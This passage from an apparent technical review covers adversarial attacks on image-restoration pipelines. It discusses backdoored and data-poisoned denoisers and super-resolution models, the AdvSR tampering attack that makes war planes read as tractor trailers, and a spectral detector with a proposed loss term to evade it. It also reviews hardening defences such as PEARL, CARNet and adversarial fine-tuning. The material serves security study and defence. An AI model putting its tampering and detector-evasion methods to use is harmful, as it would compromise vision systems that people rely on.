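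They ran three attacks with seven face detectors. The table shows the success rate (%) of one of the attacks, LowKey, for four of the detectors. Rows show the detector used to compute the attack, and columns show the detector in the recognition system.

| Attack computed with | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | Centerface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 94 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
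| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 83 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 100 |

A preprocessing mismatch can reduce an attack's success rate from 100% to 22%, but many mismatches reduce it by less than ten points. Perturbations computed with OpenCV work well on Centerface's crops, while those computed with Centerface mostly fail on OpenCV's. Different crops move and rescale the face, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the features it was meant to disturb. However, when Croft and colleagues examined attacks computed with Centerface, the overlap between crops explained only 15% of the variation in attack strength.

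The success rates also depend on the threshold for accepting a match, which differs between systems. When the LowKey attack used MTCNN, the average similarity between the original and attacked faces was 0.39 with OpenCV and 0.56 with Dlib, where 1 means identical features. The attack changed the features more in the OpenCV system but succeeded less often there. Comparing success rates within a column avoids this problem.

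Interpolation mattered much less. LowKey's similarity scores stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 across all 16 combinations of four interpolation methods for the attack and the system. The exception was another attack, the momentum iterative method (MIM), when computed with nearest-neighbour interpolation. It had almost no effect when the system used any of the other three methods (similarity 0.99). Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and discards the rest, so the attack may change only the few pixels that are kept, and methods that average neighbouring pixels would then dilute the change. This doesn't explain why MIM also did badly when the system used nearest-neighbour interpolation (similarity 0.87).

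In most of these tests, Croft and colleagues favoured the attacker by reusing the crop from the original photograph instead of detecting the face again after the attack. When they detected the face again with MTCNN, the crop moved slightly and LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The perturbation had accidentally disturbed the face detector, which weakened the attack on the recogniser. The same could happen in a pipeline with a restorer if an attack changes an intermediate result that the attacker treated as fixed.

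To help the attacker, they averaged the loss over nine randomly chosen crops and resizing operations. For LowKey computed with MTCNN, this raised success on the OpenCV system from 66% to 90%. But the random crops came from the same software library as the detectors in the test, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a detector the attacker has never tried. Random variation helped here but not in the patch experiment, perhaps because the library's crops were closer to those in the test than the simulated ISP settings were to the real cameras.

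The strength of the perturbations is also uncertain. Croft and colleagues give budgets of 8 and 12, presumably in units of 1/255, but report an average PSNR of about 12.5 dB. A change of at most 12 levels can't bring PSNR below 26.5 dB, and 12.5 dB corresponds to a typical change of 60 levels. Either the perturbations were much larger than the stated budgets or the PSNR calculation was unusual. The comparisons between detectors remain useful, but the success rates may not apply to barely visible changes.

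### Outdoor tests and deployed systems

Phan, Wei, Croft and their colleagues did not test a separate restorer, such as a derainer or dehazer, with a real camera outdoors. Neither they nor the studies of deraining and dehazing report an attack on the restoration step of a system in actual use. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a pedestrian missed in heavy rain would look like an ordinary failure, and an operator who kept only the restored video could not rerun the original frames to check.

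## Experiments with tampered super-resolution models

If an attacker alters a restoration model's weights before installation, the operator's own software adds the harmful change, even if the scene, camera and image file are all genuine.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) explain that a tampered model could enter a pipeline through a compromised model repository or malicious fine-tuning. They point out that practitioners routinely download pretrained models or have others fine-tune them. Some security tools also depend on pretrained restoration models. The defence in *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks an image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a pretrained super-resolution network, Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR, to destroy hidden patterns. If someone had tampered with that network, the defence could mislead the classifier it was meant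 to protect.

### Backdoored restorers and their triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker therefore needs access to the model or its training data, and later to the images. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into five networks for denoising and super-resolution. They assume that the attacker trains the network and offers it for download.

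Training reduces the sum of two errors:

‖f(x) − B‖₂ + ‖f(x + t) − B′‖₂

The attacker wants the denoiser to produce a chosen output when the noisy image contains a trigger, which is a universal perturbation of at most 15/255. In the simplest version, that output is an unrelated picture of a bug. To attack a classifier, Jiang and colleagues instead choose the clean image plus a second universal perturbation that misleads classifiers. The denoiser then cleans ordinary images normally, but adds the second perturbation to any image that contains the trigger.

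They computed u for ResNet-152 and tested it on three other classifiers. The table gives the results, in per cent, with MPRNet as the denoiser.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary denoiser | Accuracy, backdoored denoiser, no trigger | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| VGG19 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 81.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 74.9 |

The backdoor has almost no effect on accuracy unless the trigger is present, so an ordinary test of the pipeline would not reveal it. Once triggered, the attack works even on classifiers the attacker has never used. Jiang and colleagues also attacked three object detectors through the five denoisers, making them report objects that weren't there in 68% to 87% of cases.

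The success rates somewhat overstate the backdoor's effect. The published formula counts an attack as successful whenever the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction on the noise-free image, and some predictions would differ after ordinary denoising too. Jiang and colleagues also didn't run the triggered images through an untampered denoiser, so the trigger itself could have caused some of the errors. But the success rate on ResNet-50 was between 72.5% and 72.8% for all five denoisers, which suggests that u caused most of the errors, since all five had learned to add it.

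Fine-tuning on clean images did not remove the backdoor. After 50 more rounds of training on a set one-tenth the size of the original training set, the triggered output still matched the bug picture with an SSIM of at least 0.998. This is plausible because clean images don't contain the trigger, so the training loss hardly penalises the network's response to it.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who doesn't control the training can also plant a backdoor by publishing a dataset that someone else uses. Super-resolution datasets contain pairs of low-resolution and high-resolution images. If the attacker replaces some of the high-resolution images with an unrelated picture, anyone who looks through the data may notice. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes each high-resolution image only slightly, so that its features in a pretrained network move towards those of the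 attacker's chosen picture. The changed images had a PSNR of 29.0 dB relative to the originals, compared with 5.3 dB for Jiang and colleagues' method.

With 10% of the pairs poisoned, triggered images misled three classifiers in 67% to 79% of cases, depending on the classifier and the super-resolution model. The backdoor also lowered accuracy on untriggered images by 1.4 to 4.3 points, so it was less well hidden than the one in MPRNet.

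It is unclear how much of this success depends on the backdoor. Guo and colleagues compute the trigger by maximising the error of an untampered super-resolution network, much as in an ordinary input attack. Choi and colleagues found that such perturbations partly transfer between super-resolution networks, so the trigger might also disrupt a model without a backdoor. Measuring the backdoor's contribution would require running the triggered images through an untampered version of each model.

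Some super-resolution models copy fine textures from a second image, called the reference. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in this reference image, which users are less likely to inspect. They poisoned 20% of the training pairs and used a photo filter as the trigger. The output of one model, MASA-SR, then matched the attacker's chosen picture with a PSNR of 30.8 dB, while its PSNR on untriggered images fell only from 25.9 to 25.0 dB. The attack mostly failed on a second model, TTSR. On the same test set, none of the six triggers they tried raised the PSNR between its output and the chosen picture above 16.3 dB. They did not run a perception model on the outputs.

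### Tampering without a trigger

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed AdvSR, an attack that needs no trigger. It trains a super-resolution model to produce output that misleads a classifier whenever the image shows a class the attacker has chosen. The researchers chose war planes and trained the model to make the classifier mistake them for tractor trailers.

For each training image, AdvSR minimises

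ℓ( f(x), y′ ) + λ · ( ‖f(x) − B‖₁ + 0.01 · V( f(x), B ) )

where x is the low-resolution image and B the original. ℓ is the classifier's loss on the enlarged image when y′ counts as the correct label. For most images, y′ is the true class, but for war planes it is "tractor trailer". The term in brackets is the reconstruction error, which adds the pixel error to V, the difference between the two images in the features of a pretrained network.

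Suppose the classifier gives an enlarged war plane a 2% probability of being a tractor trailer. The classification loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. If training the restorer, with the classifier's weights fixed, raises this probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.5. A sports car that the classifier already recognises with 95% probability has a loss of only 0.05, so changing its image would reduce the loss very little.

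The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to image quality. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues set λ by choosing r, the ratio of the weighted reconstruction term to the classification loss at the start of training. For example, if the classification loss starts at 0.8 and the reconstruction error at 0.04, r = 0.05 gives λ = 1. They used r = 0.5 for SRCNN, a small three-layer network, and r = 0.05 for the larger networks EDSR and SwinIR.

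### Results with five and twenty classes

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues made their test images by blurring ImageNet photographs, mostly of vehicles, and halving their width and height. They fine-tuned one YOLOv11 classifier for 5 classes and another for 20. They also fine-tuned an untampered version of each super-resolution model on reconstruction error alone, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tampering.

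In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the untampered model and the figure after it is for the tampered one.

| Model and number of classes | PSNR (dB) | War planes read as tractor trailers (%) | War planes misread as any class (%) | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, 5 | 26.6 → 26.0 | 4 → 82 | 4 → 82 | 98.5 → 97.0 |
| EDSR, 5 | 27.5 → 26.3 | 4 → 68 | 4 → 68 | 98.0 → 97.5 |
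| SwinIR, 5 | 27.3 → 27.6 | 4 → 80 | 4 → 80 | 98.0 → 98.0 |
| SRCNN, 20 | 26.1 → 23.4 | 0 → 24 | 12 → 40 | 89.9 → 84.7 |
| EDSR, 20 | 26.9 → 20.3 | 0 → 14 | 10 → 34 | 90.1 → 87.8 |
| SwinIR, 20 | 26.1 → 20.6 | 0 → 26 | 10 → 60 | 90.3 → 85.4 |

With five classes, the tampered SwinIR is a serious threat because the classifier labels four out of five war planes as tractor trailers, and a buyer who checked only image quality would have no reason to reject the model. Its PSNR is slightly higher than that of the untampered version, its SSIM is the same, and its LPIPS is only slightly worse (0.14 against 0.12).

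With 20 classes, the attack is much weaker and easier to notice. SwinIR's SSIM falls from 0.84 to 0.48, and the enlarged images have visible artifacts and false colours. The errors are also less selective, with each tampered model causing more additional errors on the other 19 classes combined than on war planes. For SRCNN, the figures imply about 49 additional errors among 950 other images and 14 among 50 war planes, although the error rate rises much more for war planes.

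Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the 20-class classifier may be more robust, or that the two aims are harder to balance when war planes are a smaller part of the training data. Their choice of r could also explain some of the loss in quality. They divided r by four because war planes made up a twentieth of the images instead of a fifth, and this gave reconstruction less weight. Training with 20 classes and the original r would show how much of the loss comes from the smaller r.

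An earlier experiment also suggests that the number of classes isn't decisive. In *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), the classifier had at least 42 classes. It recognised 82% of war planes in the original images. After a tampered model enlarged the images, the classifier recognised only 10% and labelled 36% as trailer trucks. A version of the tampered model saved later in training produced better-looking images but a weaker attack, with 36% of war planes recognised and 28% labelled as trailer trucks. An attacker can therefore choose between a stronger attack and a less visible one. The comparison used the original images instead of the output of an untampered model, so ordinary super-resolution errors may account for part of the drop in recognition.

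All the AdvSR success rates come from 50 test images of war planes. A rate of 80% means 40 images, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the results can't reliably rank the three networks. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested only one pair of classes and one type of classifier, whose weights the attacker used during training. The test therefore doesn't show whether the tampered models would mislead a different classifier. Jiang and colleagues' results make that plausible, but their denoisers added a perturbation meant to disturb many classes, whereas AdvSR targets one.

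Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) write in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* that the team's refined attack now works with more classes, is harder to see and accepts images of any size. They cite a technical report dated October 2026 for the details. Their paper shows a war plane that the classifier labels a trailer truck with 97% to 99.9% confidence after each of the three networks processes it, but it gives no success rates. The weak results with 20 classes may therefore be out of date, though one example is little evidence of how much the attack has improved.

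### What an ordinary test could reveal

AdvSR causes ordinary photographs to be misclassified, so an operator could detect it by running labelled photographs of war planes through the pipeline. With five classes, the classifier recognised 96% of the war planes after an untampered model had upscaled the images, and only 18% to 32% after a tampered one had. A few dozen photographs would be enough to show this difference. The same test would miss a backdoor unless the photographs contained the trigger. An attacker who uses AdvSR does not need to alter images later but runs a greater risk of discovery beforehand.

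However, the operator has to measure accuracy separately for each class. If one image in a thousand shows a war plane, a tampered SwinIR that misleads the classifier on three quarters of those images lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An attacker would probably also choose a class for which the operator has few labelled examples.

Fine-tuning might work better against AdvSR than against a backdoor, because training on clean images of war planes would directly penalise the changes the tampered model makes to such images. Fine-tuning on images without war planes might leave the attack in place. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any other defence.

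### Detecting tampering from the frequency spectrum

Reid and colleagues tried to detect AdvSR from the enlarged images alone, without access to the classifier. Their detector first converts each image to brightness values and applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the image into wave patterns. Gradual changes, such as those across a sky, have low frequencies, and sharp edges have high frequencies. The power P(u,v) measures the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v.

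The detector then sorts the patterns by frequency into 256 groups, regardless of their direction, and averages the power in each:

PSD(k) = (1/|Sₖ|) · Σ P(u,v), summed over all (u,v) in Sₖ

Sₖ is the k-th group and |Sₖ| is the number of patterns in it. A set of decision trees takes these 256 averages as input and predicts whether a tampered model produced the image. Reid and colleagues trained the trees on outputs of tampered and untampered models, using a dataset with five classes.

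Detection results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen tampered output higher than a randomly chosen untampered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows how the AUC depends on which networks were in the detector's training data.

| Network tested | AUC, trained on the same network | AUC, trained on the other two | AUC, trained on all three |
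|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 0.926 | 0.564 | 0.934 |
| EDSR | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SwinIR | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.995 |

The detector averaged 0.973 when tested on a network it had trained on. It also worked well on EDSR and SwinIR when trained only on the other two networks. But when Reid and colleagues left SRCNN out of the training data, the detector labelled every tampered SRCNN output as clean. Its AUC was 0.564, so its scores barely separated tampered outputs from clean ones, and moving the threshold would not have helped much.

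The frequency spectra explain this failure. Outputs from tampered EDSR and SwinIR models have much more power at the highest frequencies than untampered outputs, while outputs from tampered SRCNN models have less at most of these frequencies. Suppose untampered outputs have a power of 1 in one of the highest frequency groups and tampered EDSR outputs have a power of 3. A detector trained on these outputs might set its threshold at 2. It would then miss a tampered SRCNN output with a power of 0.9, which is even further below the threshold than an untampered output.

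Adding SRCNN to the training data corrected the problem, so Reid and colleagues attribute it to a gap in that data. However, an operator who receives an unfamiliar type of network may not have a tampered example to train on. When SRCNN was left out of the training data, a competing detector that uses the whole map of wave strengths instead of averages by frequency did slightly better on it, but its AUC of 0.649 was still poor.

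The results also suggest that AdvSR leaves traces on images that don't show war planes. If the detector could recognise only tampered war planes, and all five classes were equally common, it would miss four fifths of the tampered outputs. Its accuracy could then be no better than about 60%, even with no false alarms, but its actual accuracy for EDSR was 97%. An operator could therefore test a suspicious model on any suitable photographs without knowing which class the attacker had chosen.

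Judging the model on many outputs should be more reliable than judging it on one. Even at the 84.5% accuracy for SRCNN, a majority vote over 25 images would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases if the errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, and voting can't correct a systematic failure such as the one on SRCNN. The detector is also unlikely to catch a backdoored restorer that produces normal images until it receives the trigger.

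### An attacker who knows about the detector

Reid and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the restorer to evade their detector. Such an attacker could add a term to the AdvSR loss:

μ · Σₖ ( log PSDₖ( f(x) ) − log PSDₖ( f₀(x) ) )²

Here f₀ is the untampered model, and μ sets how strongly training penalises differences between the two spectra. The attacker can calculate the gradient of this term without needing one for the detector's decision trees. If the 256 averages matched those of the untampered model closely enough, the trees couldn't distinguish the two models. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues had already mentioned frequency-domain regularisation as a way to make AdvSR harder to notice.

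An attacker can match the averages and still change the image in many ways. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 brightness values but only 256 averages, and images with different patterns can share the same averages because averaging discards the patterns' direction and position. The tampered SRCNN also misled the five-class classifier on 82% of war planes in the February experiment, so a large rise in high-frequency power may not be necessary for a successful attack.

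The extra term could still weaken the attack or degrade the images, especially for EDSR and SwinIR, where the detector relies mainly on the highest frequencies. A defender could also add the competing detector, which keeps the direction of the patterns and would force the attacker to match many more values. Athalye and Carlini's attack on the guided denoiser is a reason not to rely on an AUC measured against an attacker who ignored the defence. A fair test would be to retrain the restorer with the spectral term at several values of μ and, for each value, measure the detector's AUC, the image quality and the share of misread war planes.

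## Experiments on making the pipeline harder to attack

An operator can harden the restorer, the perception model or both. Hardening usually means training a network on attacked images, sometimes after changing its structure. After their deraining benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested which features make a derainer robust and built a hardened derainer from the best ones.

### Which features of a derainer help

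Yu and colleagues changed one feature at a time in RCDNet or JORDER-E, retrained the network and repeated both attacks. The table shows some of the results on RainCityscape. Scores under attack are again averages over the four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

| Derainer | SSIM, no attack | PSNR (dB), pixel-error attack | mIoU (%), pixel-error attack | mIoU (%), LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCDNet | 0.952 | 13.2 | 19.2 | 10.0 |
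| RCDNet with attention | 0.970 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 24.6 |
| RCDNet with adversarial loss | 0.931 | 17.8 | 28.6 | 23.7 |
| JORDER-E | 0.960 | 12.9 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| JORDER-E without side information | 0.963 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 25.7 |
| JORDER-E with a smaller receptive field | 0.961 | 12.6 | 22.7 | 15.0 |

Attention raises mIoU the most and does not lower SSIM on these images. The version in the table is a squeeze-and-excitation module. It averages each of the network's internal feature maps over the whole image, uses these averages to calculate one number per map, and adds that number to the map. An average over many pixels changes little when a perturbation raises some values and lowers others, which may be why the module helps. All six attention designs that Yu and colleagues tried raised mIoU and AP under both attacks, although two lowered PSNR under the pixel-error attack.

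The receptive field is the area of the input that can influence one output pixel. JORDER-E widens it with parallel convolutions that skip over pixels. Removing the two widest convolutions lowered mIoU by about 5 points under the pixel-error attack and 8 under the LPIPS attack. Removing them also makes the network smaller, so the change in receptive field may not be the only cause of the drop.

The effect of side information is less clear. JORDER-E normally learns to predict the rain's location and density as well as the clean image. Training it without these extra targets raised PSNR under the pixel-error attack by 2 dB, but it raised mIoU by less than 2 points and lowered AP from 65.1% to 62.0%.

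Yu and colleagues also varied the number of recurrent stages in RCDNet from 1 to 17 while keeping the network at about three million weights. One or two stages gave the best PSNR and SSIM under attack, and three gave the best mIoU and AP. They report one trained network per variant, so small differences could come from random initialization.

### The adversarial loss and the combined derainer

The adversarial loss adds a term to the ordinary training error:

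L_adv = λ · max ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖₂, over all δ within the budget ε

At each training step, an attack searches for the δ that changes the derained image most. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the effect of this δ, while the ordinary error term keeps f(x) close to the clean image. The constant λ balances these two aims. If λ were very large, the best network would return the same grey image for every input, because no attack could change that output. A robust derainer therefore tends to lose some accuracy on unattacked images.

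Yu and colleagues combined MPRNet with squeeze-and-excitation attention, convolutions of different widths, three recurrent stages and the adversarial loss. They then removed one of these additions at a time.

| Derainer | SSIM, no attack | PSNR (dB), pixel-error attack | mIoU (%), pixel-error attack | mIoU (%), LPIPS attack | AP (%), pixel-error attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | 0.981 | 12.8 | 39.5 | 24.5 | 72.2 |
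| Combined derainer | 0.940 | 22.8 | 75.9 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| Without adversarial loss | 0.979 | 12.7 | 47.5 | 31.1 | 73.3 |
| Without recurrent stages | 0.939 | 21.2 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| Without different widths | 0.947 | 22.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 72.3 |
| Without attention | 0.941 | 18.8 | 30.6 | 21.9 | 65.5 |

The combined derainer nearly doubles MPRNet's mIoU under the pixel-error attack and almost triples it under the LPIPS attack. The average of 75.9% across the four budgets also means that SSeg did not collapse at any of them. Even if it had scored 85% at three budgets, it would have needed about 49% at the fourth to reach that average.

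Neither the adversarial loss nor attention is enough alone. Without the loss, PSNR under attack is no better than MPRNet's. Without attention, PSNR is 6 dB better than MPRNet's, but mIoU is 9 points worse. The adversarial loss limits the total pixel change, but a smaller change can still damage the structures SSeg relies on.

The adversarial loss causes nearly all of the drop in SSIM on unattacked images. The structural changes lower SSIM only from 0.981 to 0.979, and adding the loss lowers it to 0.940. Without printed mIoU values for unattacked images, it is hard to say how much the adversarial loss reduces segmentation accuracy in ordinary rain.

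Their attack uses the hardened derainer's weights, which makes it a much better test than an attack that ignores the defence. The LPIPS attack also has a different objective from the one used in training, so the protection covers more than one attack. But both attacks target the derainer and leave out SSeg.

An attack on SSeg's loss could do more harm than the pixel-error attack. Under the pixel-error attack, the combined derainer's PSNR corresponds to a typical error of 18 levels, part of which is its ordinary error. An attacker who could use even half of that error to exploit SSeg's weaknesses might do serious damage, since PSPNet failed in Jiao and colleagues' test with a perturbation of at most 8 levels. The attack also took only 20 steps from one random start, and Yu and colleagues don't mention restarts. Restormer's PSNR in deblurring was still falling after 20 steps, so a longer attack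 might lower these scores too.

### PEARL: a derainer trained on attacks against the segmenter

Jiao and colleagues also harden the derainer, but they choose the training perturbations differently. Their method, PEARL, first computes the perturbation δ that most increases the segmenter's loss ℓ(x + δ) on the rainy image x, then trains the derainer f to reduce the error between f(x + δ) and the clean image B. The derainer learns to remove the rain and the perturbation together, while the segmenter keeps the weights it learned on clean images.

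An optional addition, the auxiliary mirror attack, changes the derainer's training target from B to B + δₘ, where δₘ is a second perturbation computed to lower the segmenter's loss. The derained image then contains a faint pattern that helps the segmenter. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser seemed to produce such a pattern without an explicit target for it.

Jiao and colleagues compared PEARL with hardening the segmenter by training it on attacked images. The table gives mIoU in per cent. In the PSPNet columns, the attack budget is 8/255, and the BIM and PGD attacks take ten steps. For the last two columns, they placed a different segmenter, DeepLabv3, after derainers trained using PEARL with PSPNet.

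| Derainer and segmenter | PSPNet, BIM | PSPNet, PGD | PSPNet, CW | DeepLabv3, no attack | DeepLabv3, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No derainer, hardened segmenter | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Both ordinary | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Ordinary derainer, hardened segmenter | 31.4 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 43.9 |
| PEARL derainer, ordinary segmenter | 41.0 | 41.7 | 46.2 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| PEARL derainer with mirror attack, ordinary segmenter | 43.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

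The hardened segmenter is almost useless on attacked rainy images without a derainer, but it reaches more than 31% mIoU when an ordinary derainer processes the images first. PEARL scores about 10 points higher than that, and it keeps its advantage with DeepLabv3. Jiao and colleagues also tested the derainer on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, with a segmenter trained on that dataset. Under PGD, mIoU was 43.3% with PEARL and 36.3% with a hardened segmenter.

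### Why the comparison favours PEARL

The published formula computes the attack on the segmenter alone. When the segmenter is hardened, the attack therefore takes the defence into account. Jiao and colleagues remark that the perturbations became stronger as the segmenter became more robust, so they apparently recomputed them for it. PEARL's defence is entirely in the hardened derainer, which the formula leaves out. Its 10-point advantage therefore doesn't show that hardening the derainer is better than hardening the segmenter.

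A two-pixel image shows what PEARL's training could miss. Suppose again that the gradient of the segmenter's loss is (1, 1), so the training perturbation is (ε, ε), and that the derainer has the Jacobian

J_f = [ 2  −2 ; 0  0 ]

The two changes cancel, so the derained image stays the same and PEARL has nothing to correct. But an attacker who includes the derainer would choose (ε, −ε). This raises both the first derained value and the loss by 4ε, whereas the loss could rise by at most 2ε without a derainer. Training on ordinary rainy images might prevent this amplification, but training on the attacked images would not. The adversarial loss that Yu and colleagues use would penalise it, because its inner attack searches for the perturbation that changes the derainer's output most.

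The test attacks also use the correct labels, so a perturbation could contain information about them. The mirror attack trains the derainer to turn a harmful perturbation into a helpful one, and reversing the attacker's pattern may be an easy way to do that. Attacks aimed at a random wrong label, or computed from the segmenter's own predictions, would help test this conjecture.

Training used BIM, not PGD or CW. But PGD works almost like BIM, and all three attacks follow gradients, so testing on PGD and CW provides little evidence about how the pipeline would handle very different attacks.

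PEARL's effect on unattacked images is also hard to judge. On rainy images without a perturbation, it brought the derained images closer to the clean ones, raising PSNR from 31.4 to 33.1 dB, but lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 37.5% to 32.0%. However, 32.0% is below the 41% to 46% in the table for attacked images, and an attack should not improve segmentation that much. The share of correctly labelled pixels falls as expected, from 96% without an attack to 84% to 87% under the same attacks, so the two experiments may have calculated mIoU differently. The 5.5-point drop in mIoU is probably more reliable than either figure alone because both figures come from the same experiment.

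The DeepLabv3 results are more plausible, because every attack lowers the model's score. Without an attack, DeepLabv3 scores 6.5 points higher with PEARL's derainer than a hardened DeepLabv3 does with an ordinary derainer. Hardening the segmenter thus seems to lower the score in ordinary rain more than PEARL's derainer does, but we can't tell how much either defence lowers it without a run that pairs an ordinary segmenter with an ordinary derainer.

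### CARNet: training an enhancer and a detector together

In *CARNet*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2023) train an underwater enhancer together with the detector SSD. They start from the idea that perturbations consist mostly of fine, high-frequency patterns. The enhancer is an invertible network, so it can run in both directions without losing information. Run forwards, it splits the underwater image into a small, corrected image and a set of fine details, which also contain most of the perturbation. CARNet replaces these details with random numbers, then runs backwards to build the full-size enhanced image. During training, it learns to produce suitable detail from the small image.

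A second network, the attack pattern discriminator, estimates what kind of attack the image contains. The enhancer has several versions of each convolution and mixes them according to this estimate. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack on appearance often has little effect on detection, and vice versa, so one fixed set of weights would struggle to remove both kinds of attack.

Training therefore uses two attacks. The first attacks appearance by maximising

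‖ f(x + δ) − B ‖₁ − ‖ f(x + δ) − x ‖₁

where B is the clean reference image. It pushes the output away from B and towards the unenhanced image x, much like the input-close attack on derainers. The second, the class-weighted attack (CWA), raises the detector's loss.

The table gives mean average precision in per cent for three datasets. TACL is one of eight other enhancers that Zhang and colleagues trained with SSD in the same adversarial way.

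| System | RUIE, no attack | RUIE, CWA | Aquarium, no attack | Aquarium, CWA | UTDAC2020, no attack | UTDAC2020, CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD alone | 91.4 | 9.9 | 55.4 | 1.0 | 67.3 | 0.2 |
| Hardened SSD alone | 57.4 | 40.3 | 26.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| TACL with SSD | 82.2 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 27.1 | 31.2 | 18.0 |
| CARNet with SSD | 90.3 | 81.1 | 51.8 | 32.0 | 44.3 | 21.6 |

On RUIE, CARNet lowers the detector's precision by only about a point when there is no attack, and it preserves most of that precision under attack. Hardening SSD alone lowers precision by 34 points when there is no attack and gives half as much protection. All eight rival enhancers also beat the hardened SSD under CWA on this dataset, so the advantage of a jointly trained enhancer doesn't depend on CARNet's design.

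The results on the other datasets are less encouraging. On UTDAC2020, CARNet lowers the detector's score by 23 points when there is no attack, and the detector scores only 21.6% under CWA. Aquarium has only 63 test images. Four rival enhancers, including TACL, have the same five scores on UTDAC2020, which looks like a copying error, so CARNet's lead over them there is uncertain.

SSD alone also detects animals in unattacked images better than any pipeline with an enhancer. No run pairs an ordinary enhancer with an ordinary detector, so the drop in performance could come from enhancement, adversarial training, or both.

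Zhang and colleagues tested three detection attacks besides CWA, and none lowered CARNet's precision further on RUIE. They don't report the attack budget, the number of steps, or whether they computed the detection attacks through the enhancer. If they computed the attacks for SSD alone, any enhancer that altered the image enough would disrupt them. An adaptive attacker would also have to include the discriminator in the attack and average the gradient over many draws of the random details.

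Their attack on appearance may have been weak. It lowered the PSNR of FUnIE-GAN, one of the rival enhancers, by only 0.4 dB, from 15.8 to 15.4 dB. In *Unrevealed Threats*, the same design lost 20.9 dB. Adversarial training could account for part of this difference, but after such a small loss, a defence had little image quality to restore.

### Fine-tuning dehazers

Other researchers measured only image quality. Their experiments can't show whether recognition survives, but they give the cost on unattacked images more precisely.

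Training a robust restorer from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* starts from networks that are already trained. One method adds a scaling factor after each transformer block and trains only these factors and the network's bias values. Another follows each block with a linear layer that initially leaves its input unchanged. Training either uses attacked images directly or adds a penalty, with weight λ, on the difference between the attacked and unattacked outputs, as in the adversarial loss for derainers.

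All training attacks had a budget of 1/255. The table gives PSNR in decibels for the smallest of the three dehazers. In the last column, the attacker may change eight pixels by any amount, a type of attack not used in training.

| Version | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | Eight pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dehazer | 33.7 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 29.2 |
| Scales and biases, attacked images | 29.1 | 25.4 | 19.1 | 28.3 |
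| New layers, attacked images | 31.5 | 26.5 | 19.4 | 29.8 |
| New layers, penalty with λ = 1 | 30.9 | 26.5 | 19.8 | 29.5 |
| New layers, penalty with λ = 0.5 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 16.7 | 30.9 |
| New layers, penalty with λ = 0.1 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 29.4 |

The last three rows show the trade-off. With λ = 0.1, the dehazer keeps its quality on unattacked images but gains less than 1 dB at 1/255. With λ = 1, it loses almost 3 dB without an attack and gains 10 dB under one. Training only the scales and biases, which make up 0.12% of the weights, gains 9 dB at 1/255 but loses 4.6 dB without an attack.

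Protection weakens when the attack differs from the one used in training. At 4/255, the best version scores 11 dB lower than it does without an attack. Against the eight-pixel attack, fine-tuning gains at most 1.7 dB, and the version with only its scales and biases fine-tuned does worse than the original.

The gains carry over to new scenes. On 50 drone images from HazyDet, a 1/255 attack reduced the original dehazer's output to 12.8 dB, worse than the hazy input at 14.9 dB. Under the same attack, a fine-tuned version reached 16.2 dB, and without an attack it scored only 0.3 dB below the original. HazyDet also has object detection labels, so it would be easy to run a detector on these outputs and test whether the extra 3.4 dB helps recognition.

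### Purification and frequency masks

An operator can also clean the image before the restorer receives it, instead of training the restorer on attacks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* for cameras under a phone's display, whose pixels blur the picture and cause flare. They purify the image with a diffusion model, using about 100 steps of noise. Purification also changes the blur and flare the restorer was trained to remove, so they fine-tune the restorer on purified images, which requires no attacked training images.

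The table gives PSNR in decibels for the restorer DISCNet.

| Defence | No attack | PGD on pixel error | PGD on LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 30.2 | 29.9 |
| Adversarial training | 34.1 | 30.2 | 29.4 |
| Purification | 32.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
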